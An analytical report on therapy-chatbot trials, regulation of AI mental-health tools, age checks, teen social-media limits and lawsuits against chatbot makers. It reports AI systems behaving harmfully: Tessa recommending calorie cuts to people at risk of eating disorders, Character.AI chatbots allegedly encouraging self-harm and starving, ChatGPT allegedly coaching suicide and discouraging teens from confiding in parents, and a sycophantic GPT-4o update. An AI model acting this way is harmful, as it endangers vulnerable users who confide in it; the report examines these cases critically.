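Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth College, produced the most impressive results. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder for *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. The chatbot's own effect is probably smaller, because these percentages measure the total change in Therabot's users, and people on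 waiting lists often improve somewhat as well.

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also makes almost any treatment look good, because people on the list get no attention and know they are missing something. Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies and stepped in when one was inappropriate, for example when it gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supported by staff, and Therabot might not do as well, or be as safe, without them. The researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

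It is unclear whether Therabot's trial had any adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the 13 corrected replies as such, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, which describes a pilot of a CBT chatbot in group therapy, cites the same trial as having had none. Both readings are possible because the field has no agreed definition of an adverse event. A bad reply that a clinician corrects within minutes may not harm the patient, but a safety log should still include it.

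Woebot's trial compared a generative version of the chatbot with the scripted one, which is a fairer test of what generative AI adds. Both groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar bond with the chatbot. Users rated 98% of the generative version's summaries of their problems as accurate, compared with 69% of the scripted version's.

The company's researchers then read all 2,207 generated replies and found that none had broken the rules. But the rules only banned medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. When one user wrote only that they felt hungover, the chatbot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories", and the reply passed. The 100% score shows that the chatbot avoided a few specific mistakes, but it does not show whether its replies were otherwise good for patients.

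In the most demanding comparison, McFadyen and colleagues gave 322 people the Limbic Care app and 209 a digital workbook with the same CBT material. App users spent 60.7 minutes with the material over six weeks and workbook users spent 15.9, although some workbook users printed theirs and read it on paper. Yet depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, a difference that was not statistically significant.

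Nearly four times as much use brought no measurable extra relief. This matters because developers often present engagement as a sign that a product is helping, and the trial had made engagement a main outcome. People who chose the app's guided therapy sessions did improve more in daily functioning than active workbook users, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

In the same trial, 36.96% of app users and 38.28% of workbook users reported at least one adverse event. These events included infections, injuries, anxiety and trouble at work, so the high percentages are not alarming. The difference (app minus workbook) is −1.3 percentage points, and a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +7. The app could therefore have raised the share of people with an adverse event by several points without the trial detecting it.

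App users reported 190 events, and only one report included a complaint about the app, which was that it had not relieved the person's work stress. The paper gives this as 0.05% of the events, but one in 190 is about 0.5%. The low figure is only mildly reassuring because people can't always tell what has made them worse. Someone who spends her evenings with an app and stops seeing friends might report loneliness without mentioning the app.

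Depression scores in Spring Health's pilot fell from 10.1 to 8.8 on an eight-item version of the PHQ-9. This is weak evidence of benefit because the pilot had no comparison group, and many people sign up during a bad spell that would have passed anyway. Participants who started with worse depression improved more, which fits this explanation. Participants also earned $50 a week for using the chatbot for an hour, and only about 40% agreed that its responses helped their mental health.

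Most of the wider evidence concerns older chatbot technology. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants in total. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (95% CI 0.17 to 0.62) but had no clear effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots selected prepared replies instead of generating new ones. The review includes neither Therabot nor Limbic Care, although the Limbic trial appears to meet its criteria and was published months before its last search. The average result is therefore much stronger evidence for scripted CBT programs than for chatbots built on modern language models.

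### What "no serious events" can rule out

None of the 322 Limbic users reported a serious adverse event, the category for outcomes such as death, a threat to life or a stay in hospital. That does not mean the true rate is zero. If each person has a chance p of a serious event, and one person's risk doesn't affect another's, the chance that none of n people has one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually look for the highest p that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no events:

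(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This "rule of three" gives 0.93% for 322 people, or about one in 107. If the true rate were 0.5%, a trial of this size would have a 20% chance of recording no serious events.

| Result | Number observed | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
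| No serious event with Limbic Care | 322 people | 0.93% |
| No participant needing outreach in Spring Health's pilot | 125 people | 2.4% |
| No serious event with generative Woebot | 81 people | 3.7% |
| No generated Woebot reply that broke a rule | 2,207 replies | 0.14% |

The last row looks much better only because it counts replies. Each person in the trial received about 27 replies, so a failure rate of 0.14% per reply would affect nearly 4% of people over two weeks. Replies to the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 2,207 replies provide less information than 2,207 independent tests would.

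An app that seriously harmed 0.93% of its 10 million users would harm 93,000 people. The trial provides no evidence of a rate that high, but it does not rule one out.

Even these limits are optimistic, because the Limbic trial relied on weekly surveys and about 17% of people did not complete the last one. Anyone in hospital that week would have been especially unlikely to fill it in. The trial also excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so its upper limit does not apply to them.

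To put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of serious events, a trial would need 30,000 people without a single such event. Some people in a group that large will end up in hospital whatever app they use, so researchers would need a comparison group. If one person in 1,000 normally had a serious event and a chatbot doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No therapy chatbot trial has come close to this size, so services have to keep logging events for as long as people use the product.

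### Tessa and changes after testing

Good trial results are of little use to patients if the company later changes the product. The clearest example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis designed it as a scripted prevention programme. In a randomised trial with 700 women, it reduced concerns about weight and body shape.

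In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise, and pointed people to its chatbot, Tessa, among other resources. At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, posted what the chatbot had told her. It had recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weighing herself regularly. NEDA took Tessa down within days.

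Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative AI to its system after the trial, so patients were no longer using the version that had been tested. NEDA and the researchers said they had not known about or approved the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it.

The advice was also a kind that ordinary filters miss, because it contains no offensive words or mention of self-harm, and doctors give similar advice to many overweight patients. It was dangerous because of the people likely to read it. A filter for a service like this has to be designed for the service's purpose, and someone has to repeat the original tests whenever the system changes, including tests with simulated patients who ask about dieting.

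The failure was worse because NEDA was removing its helpline just as it came to rely more on software. A weaker chatbot can be acceptable if patients can easily reach a person.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a procedure that addresses part of this problem. According to TechInformed, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. Under such a plan, a company might update a list of helplines without another review. Replacing scripted answers with open-ended ones would be hard to describe as a small planned change, so it should trigger a new review.

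### Why Woebot closed its app

Woebot's maker shut down its app on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. No known case of harm prompted the closure. Meeting the requirements was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and the FDA had given developers no guidance on how to test products based on language models.

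Woebot had pursued regulatory approval more seriously than most. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) notes that in 2021 the FDA designated the company's program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough". The designation brings closer contact with the agency and faster review, but the company still has to show that the product is safe and effective. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid the FDA.

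This is one founder's account, and competition from free chatbots may have played a part. The outcome was still perverse, because a cautious, mostly scripted product disappeared while people could go on confiding in general-purpose chatbots that had never sought authorisation to treat anyone. A regulator that only makes careful products more expensive to develop will push developers and their users towards chatbots that don't seek authorisation.

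Founder Joe Braidwood closed another therapy app, Yara AI, after deciding it was too dangerous, as Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*. Better FDA guidance would not by itself have made Yara safe, even though it might have kept Woebot open.

### What regulators require

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition by late September 2026. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) found none among the 1,614 devices on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices. Moen works for an app company, but anyone can check the list. The digital treatments the FDA has authorised are narrower. For example, Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, doesn't hold open conversations.

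Whether a chatbot needs authorisation depends largely on what it is for. At a meeting of outside advisers in November 2025, the FDA described three categories: software that is not a medical device, low-risk functions for which it chooses not to enforce its rules, and devices that it must review before sale. An app that offers breathing exercises for everyday stress would usually not need review, but one that claims to treat major depression would.

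The FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression who did not want ordinary therapy. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that they were reluctant to recommend it for children, or for people at risk of severe depression or suicide, without a clinician's oversight. They were also uneasy about a version available without a prescription. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), they also wanted clear definitions of adverse events and a way to report them. Olisaeloka and colleagues found these safeguards least often.

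In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments. Under its proposed framework, the level of risk depends on how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. A chatbot that drafts exercises for a therapist to approve would rank low on both, while one that decides by itself whether a suicidal patient needs a phone call would rank high.

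Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies submitted hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part framework but wants it to exclude software that does not legally count as a device. For emotional harm, that legal boundary may matter more than anything inside the framework, since most people who seek comfort from a chatbot use one that is not legally a device. A discussion paper creates no obligations, so developers still lack the guidance that Darcy wanted.

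The FDA may be letting medical AI reach patients first and leaving proof of its safety until later, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a report on a news aggregator. If therapy chatbots could use such a route, their safety would depend mainly on monitoring after release, which developers have so far done badly.

In Britain, guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats mental health software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a condition, and does more than simple tasks such as displaying fixed information. Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the agency. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider the British guidance a good basis for reporting adverse events, but think it needs adapting to chatbots that talk to patients autonomously.

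The National Health Service (NHS) adds its own clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a named clinician to take responsibility for safety and a hazard log that records what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and what will reduce the risk. Because DCB0160 applies to the hospital using a product, the hospital can't rely only on the manufacturer's assurances. It has to ask, for example, who will read an alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Under similar rules, someone at NEDA would at least have been responsible for asking what Cass had changed.

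Several American states have restricted AI therapy. A 2025 Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for administration and some support tasks, but bars AI from conducting therapy with clients or making treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. Law360 reported in November 2025 that the Texas attorney general had begun investigating how companies market chatbots as mental health tools.

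A ban on AI therapy protects people from apps falsely presented as therapists, but it could also keep out a supervised service like Therabot while leaving people free to discuss the same problems with ChatGPT. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that language models regularly work as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose labels such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid regulation. A rule based on what a product does would be harder to evade but also harder to write, because someone may use a chatbot mostly for tasks like spreadsheets and only briefly for therapy.

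### What general-purpose chatbots could adopt

General-purpose chatbots could fairly easily adopt the safeguards that consist of software or testing. Large companies already run separate classifiers for suicide risk, and they could copy the rule that certain messages never reach the language model, though they would have to apply it sparingly. Woebot could answer with a list of helplines because it offered a few short exercises, but someone who has talked to Claude for an hour may need a reply that takes account of what they have said.

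Control over changes would work just as well for general-purpose chatbots, and it may be the most valuable lesson from Tessa. A company can repeat its mental health tests before each update, keep the old version ready and delay the release if results get worse. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have been a good case for these checks. They would slow developers down because general-purpose chatbots change far more often than medical devices, but automated tests with simulated users make them practical.

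A stated purpose is harder to transfer to general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI can't say that ChatGPT is only for low mood, and a notice that it is not a therapist does little if users find that it behaves like one. Excluding people works even less well. Researchers running a trial can refuse a suicidal applicant and refer them elsewhere, but when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, some will be suicidal regardless of its terms of service, and turning them away could leave them alone when they most need help.

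Services can have humans review alerts within two hours only if they have few patients. If 8% of 900 million users triggered an alert every two weeks, as in Spring Health's pilot, reviewers would face 36 million alerts a week. At ten minutes each, that would take about 150,000 full-time staff. The pilot's users all had symptoms and its classifier was unusually sensitive, so the real number of alerts would be much lower. But even a hundredth as many alerts would require 1,500 people trained to judge suicide risk. Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that services can review every conversation at scale, and suggest that software should select the riskiest for staff to read.

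Phoning a user in crisis requires consent and contact details as well as staff. Spring Health's participants had given their consent and agreed to monitoring, and clinicians knew whom to call, whereas a ChatGPT user may have given only an email address. Collecting everyone's phone number and location in case of a crisis would create a large privacy risk to help a small minority. It makes more sense to let people opt in, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does, or to refer them to a service that can enrol them properly.

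It remains uncertain how much protection the safeguards add together. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between the two kinds of chatbot. But with only about 60 people per group, the true rate of serious events could still be 5% even if none occurred in the trial.

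Large companies could do much better than this, because they have far more users than clinical trials have participants. OpenAI or Google could invite a random sample of users to answer Limbic's weekly question about new health problems, and randomly give some of them a version with stronger safeguards. With 50,000 volunteers, they could detect a doubling of an event that normally affects one person in 1,000. They would need users' consent, an outside body to hold the answers, and staff to contact people who stopped replying, since those people are the most likely to have come to harm.

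## Age checks, time limits and legal duties

Legislators and courts have mostly tried to control who uses a chatbot or social platform and for how long, or to make companies pay when a user comes to harm. They can't supervise conversations as a therapy app can, by choosing its patients and having a clinician read its alerts. Most of the limits on use apply only to minors, so a company first has to find out which users are minors.

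### How age assurance works

Age assurance means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. The simplest is to ask for a date of birth, which stops only children who answer honestly. Another is behavioural estimation, in which a model infers age from how someone uses the product. ChatGPT has done this since January 2026, using signals such as how old the account is and when the person is active. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for minors, which an adult can leave by submitting a selfie or an ID.

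A face scan estimates age from a photo or short video, without needing to identify the person. A document check compares a passport or driving licence with the user's face. It is usually the most accurate method, but some adults have no ID, and the records can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had been using to review age-related appeals.

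In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six age-estimation algorithms on millions of face photos from government records. On visa photos, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in a 2014 test to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces.

An average error of three years matters a great deal near the age limit. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, so that an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9. If the company treats everyone whose estimated age is above a threshold T as an adult, then

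chance of passing as an adult = Φ((true age − T) ÷ 3.9)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The company can choose T, and a higher one catches more minors but also more adults:

| Threshold | 16-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds treated as minors | 30-year-olds treated as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 1% | 90% | 10% |

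No threshold is right for every product. Treating a 20-year-old as a minor does little harm if she only has to show a licence, but more if she has no ID and loses access to a companion chatbot she has talked to for two years.

The share of flagged users who are adults also depends on what proportion of all users are minors. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's 100 million users are minors, and a check detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 4.5 million minors and 4.75 million adults, and miss 500,000 minors. The adults, more than half of those flagged, would have to provide a selfie or an ID to get the ordinary version back. A company can reduce the number of adults wrongly flagged by combining methods, for instance by scanning faces only when the behavioural estimate is uncertain.

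These calculations also assume that users don't cheat. A child can get past even a perfectly accurate check by using an older brother's face or account, and Australia's experience suggests that this is common.

### What Meta agreed to

The largest set of limits on social media in the United States comes from a settlement rather than a law. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion over a decade ($17 billion in early reports) to end the trial brought by American states over its effects on teenagers. That is about $1.8 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion, so the changes to Instagram and Facebook may matter more than the money.

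ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- hidden "like" counts
- stronger age checks, with regular outside audits and targets for the share of minors whom Meta mistakes for adults

If Meta removes a child under 13, it must also check the ages of that child's friends. This is a sensible use of what the company knows, since children tend to have friends their own age.

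The time limit should work better than the advice that failed in the Carleton University experiments, because software enforces it. But a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok. In the large deactivation trial, adults who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The night block has some support from the British pilot, in which a curfew seemed to help teenagers sleep. However, that curfew began at 9pm, and a 13-year-old who scrolls until midnight on a school night has already lost a lot of sleep.

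Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that it "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the time limit to rationing cigarettes because it shortens exposure without changing what Meta delivers. He viewed the age checks more favorably because they come with measurements and independent testing.

Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, wanted Meta to turn off recommendation algorithms for minors by default. Under the settlement, teenagers can choose a chronological feed or switch off video autoplay, but they have to do it themselves. Few are likely to, since people seldom change default settings. The benefit of a chronological default is less certain, because trials have not yet shown that it improves mental health.

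Béjar's objection seems the more serious of the two. Someone outside Meta can audit an error rate because both sides agree on what a 15-year-old is, but they don't agree on what counts as a harmful recommendation. If Meta supplies that definition, it can meet its obligations without addressing much of what its critics worry about.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia went further on 10 December 2025, when it began to require major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 people for a two-year study of the ban. After three months, more than eight in ten children were still using social media, and most of those aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026).

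Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with their own accounts fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 42%. But the law restricts accounts rather than viewing, so a child can still watch YouTube without signing in.

A smaller study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia and published in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) gives the ways round the checks:

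| Experience reported | Share of adolescents |
|---|---|
| Met some kind of age check | About two-thirds |
| Used a fake account | 15–19% |
| Used someone else's account | 9–29% |
| Used a private browser mode | Up to 11% |

The most common checks required a date of birth or a photo, and about a third of participants faced no check. The ban's weak start is therefore poor evidence of how well strict checks would work. eSafety also blames the platforms for failing to introduce effective checks.

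Daily use in the Newcastle study stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The ban doesn't apply to the oldest group, so they provide a rough comparison. If younger teenagers' use would otherwise have risen too, the ban had a slightly larger effect than the raw figures show. But older teenagers differ in other ways, such as having more freedom in the evenings, and 408 people is a small sample to divide by age.

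iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a law can do good even if many people break it. But the main argument for banning a whole age group is that children lose less by leaving if their friends leave too, and Australia has not yet tested that argument because more than 80% of the children are still on the platforms. The results are also about use, so they can't show whether the children who did leave feel any better.

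The ban may have a drawback, since parents knew less about their children's social media use after it than before. A 13-year-old with a secret account may find it harder to tell her mother that a stranger is threatening to share her photos.

### Limits on teenagers' use of chatbots

A ban on social media could lead children to use chatbots instead. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that eSafety found no statistically significant change in chatbot use. This is only weak evidence against such a shift, because most of the children had not given up social media and so had little extra time for chatbots.

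Character.AI has set the strictest limit of any large companion app. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first capped their sessions at two hours a day, then removed the feature on 25 November, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. A ban like this removes the risk of a harmful conversation only for teenagers whom the age check identifies. It also ended their existing relationships with chatbots. It is unknown how many of them moved to another app, or how many slept better and saw more of their friends.

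In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual chats. Two months later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media said that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Even if a protection worked on every test message, that would not show whether teenagers who use this version come to less harm than those who claim to be adults.

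ChatGPT also suggests a break after extended use. In reply to its critics, OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (quoted in Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If so, break reminders reach only a small minority, but these may be the right people to reach, because signs of dependence are concentrated among the heaviest users.

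It is doubtful that break reminders help heavy users. A reminder is easy to dismiss, and the people who most need one are those who find it hard to stop. Many reminders also state that the chatbot isn't human, which users of companion apps already know. Someone who has just confided in a companion may find that message hurtful. The evidence so far doesn't show that break reminders reduce emotional harm. A company could easily test this by showing them to half of its heavy users and asking both halves about their sleep and social lives a month later.

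### What the law requires of companion chatbots

Several governments have nevertheless made reminders compulsory. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, took effect at the start of 2026, after the governor approved it on 13 October 2025.

The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned certain manipulative or exploitative systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, with requirements that went beyond those of the American laws.

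| Duty | California | New York | European Union | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | At the start, then every three hours | Unless it is obvious | Yes |
| Respond to suicide risk | Published protocol, with referral to crisis services | Protocol to detect risk and refer | No specific duty | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
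| Suggest a break | Every three hours, for known minors | No | No | After two hours of continuous use |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured users | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Fines by regulators | Regulators |

The wording of California's break rule limits its reach. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, applies the rule to a user whom the operator "knows is a minor", and to "continuing" interactions. A company that has never checked a girl's age may not know that she is 14. Even if it does, she might get one notice in five hours of use if she talks to a companion for two hours before school and three hours after dinner.

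California also requires companies to report each year to its Office of Suicide Prevention. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports must include how many times a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, but no personal information. This is progress, because nobody outside the companies has had such figures. But a rising number could mean that more users are in crisis, that the software detects them better or that it raises more false alarms. To tell these apart, the state would also need to know how often the chatbot missed someone in crisis and whether anyone used the referral.

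The most powerful part of the Californian law may be its private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims expects intense scrutiny of the law for this reason, and warns that it could cover some chatbots that weren't designed purely for companionship. That breadth is useful for preventing emotional harm, since many people confide in general-purpose chatbots, but it also gives companies a reason to make those chatbots colder or quicker to recite a hotline number.

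China's draft addresses the weakest point in the American laws, which let a company meet its duty by displaying a hotline number. Having a person take over the conversation would help someone who can't bring themselves to call. But it requires staff to be available at all hours, and a relative can learn what the user said in confidence without the user's agreement.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

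Where no specific law applies, a family that blames a chatbot for a death has to rely on older rules about dangerous products and careless conduct. The best-known American ruling on how those rules apply to a companion chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google go ahead.

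Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI within a couple of months, had grown withdrawn, and believed he had fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. The defendants argued that the case should fail even if all such allegations were true, so the judge had to assume at that stage that they were, and the order is not evidence for them.

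The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred all the claims. They compared conversations with a character to video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected. Judge Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at this stage, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. Speech expresses something, and it is unclear whether any person makes an expressive choice when a model generates the words.

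The other dispute was whether the app is a product, since Florida's strict liability for defects applies only to products. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so nobody can bring such a claim over the plot of a novel. Judge Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arise from its design, such as the lack of age checks or the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms, but not where they arise from the ideas expressed in a conversation.

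This distinction fits some kinds of emotional harm better than others. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer about dieting, the harm comes from the words, so a product claim looks weak. If months of affectionate messages draw a boy away from his friends, his family can point to design choices such as the simulated feelings or the lack of a time limit. Missing features may fit too, since Garcia also complained that the app had no way to report problems. But the line is blurred, because a message that says "I love you" is both an expression and the output of a system designed to say such things.

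Judge Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control that risk. She also allowed the claims that Google had aided the company, that the defendants had failed to warn parents, and that characters had deceived users by insisting they were real people. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. This older law fits harm done through a screen poorly, because in Florida it usually requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be directed at the person suing or happen in her presence.

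Critics thought the order took free speech too lightly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope and encourage more of them to sue. Both criticisms have some force, because the ruling was provisional and doesn't bind other courts.

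No higher court will now review the ruling in this case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The settlement was still pending in late February, when lawyers were arguing over their fees. KEYT reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

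As a result, no court decided whether Character.AI contributed to Sewell Setzer's death. According to the complaint, a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media because nobody had mentioned the chatbot. A jury would have struggled to separate the app's effect from the effects of his illness and everything else in his life, because nobody could know what would have happened without the app.

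### The states' lawsuits against chatbot companies

State attorneys general have since become involved. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, but parts of its complaint became public only in October. The complaint alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots insulted a user who was worried about their weight, told that user to starve, and encouraged other users to harm themselves. Oberoi (2026) notes in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the circumstances of these exchanges are unclear. The complaint doesn't give the users' ages, though it says that some were children. Oberoi tried the platform and could not reproduce the behaviour, but one reporter's short test is little evidence either way. A few days later, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup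 Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Florida has sued OpenAI, and at least eight more states did so in October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

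OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It said it works with outside experts, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical tasks. That figure doesn't answer the allegations, because a teenager who usually uses ChatGPT for homework can also turn to it in a crisis. The company also wants rules that apply to the whole industry rather than to one firm.

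Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the August 2026 version for teenagers. This would not excuse earlier conduct, but it could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change. The states respond that the current version is not clearly safer.

These cases rely on consumer protection laws, so the states can focus on whether OpenAI's practices were unfair or its statements misleading. Unlike a bereaved family, they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's illness or death. That makes the cases easier to win but less informative about emotional harm, because a court could find that OpenAI exaggerated its testing without learning how many users were worse off as a result.

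### What trials and settlements can establish

Social media companies have faced such claims for longer. Lawyers have filed more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California alone, according to Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial* (2026). The courts choose a few as test cases so both sides can see how juries respond before negotiating over the rest. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of these trials.

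Later test cases ended early. One 15-year-old withdrew her suit because, her lawyer said, she wanted to move on with her life. Meta settled another case before a trial planned for November (CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026)). Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

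A settlement is poor evidence of whether a platform caused harm. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and make its internal messages public. A family may accept because the money is certain and another year of litigation would be painful. A verdict is better evidence because a jury has heard both sides. But it concerns one person, and in a civil case the jury only has to find the claim more likely true than not. Lawyers also pick strong plaintiffs for the first trials if they can, so one win can't show how often a platform harms its other users.

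Lawsuits can still add to what researchers know, because a court can force a company to hand over documents that it would not otherwise publish. A settlement usually ends that process. The states' agreement with Meta, as announced, pays for outside audits of how well the company guesses ages. The states could also have asked for outside access to data on sleep, distress and time spent, which would show whether the two-hour limit and the midnight block help teenagers.
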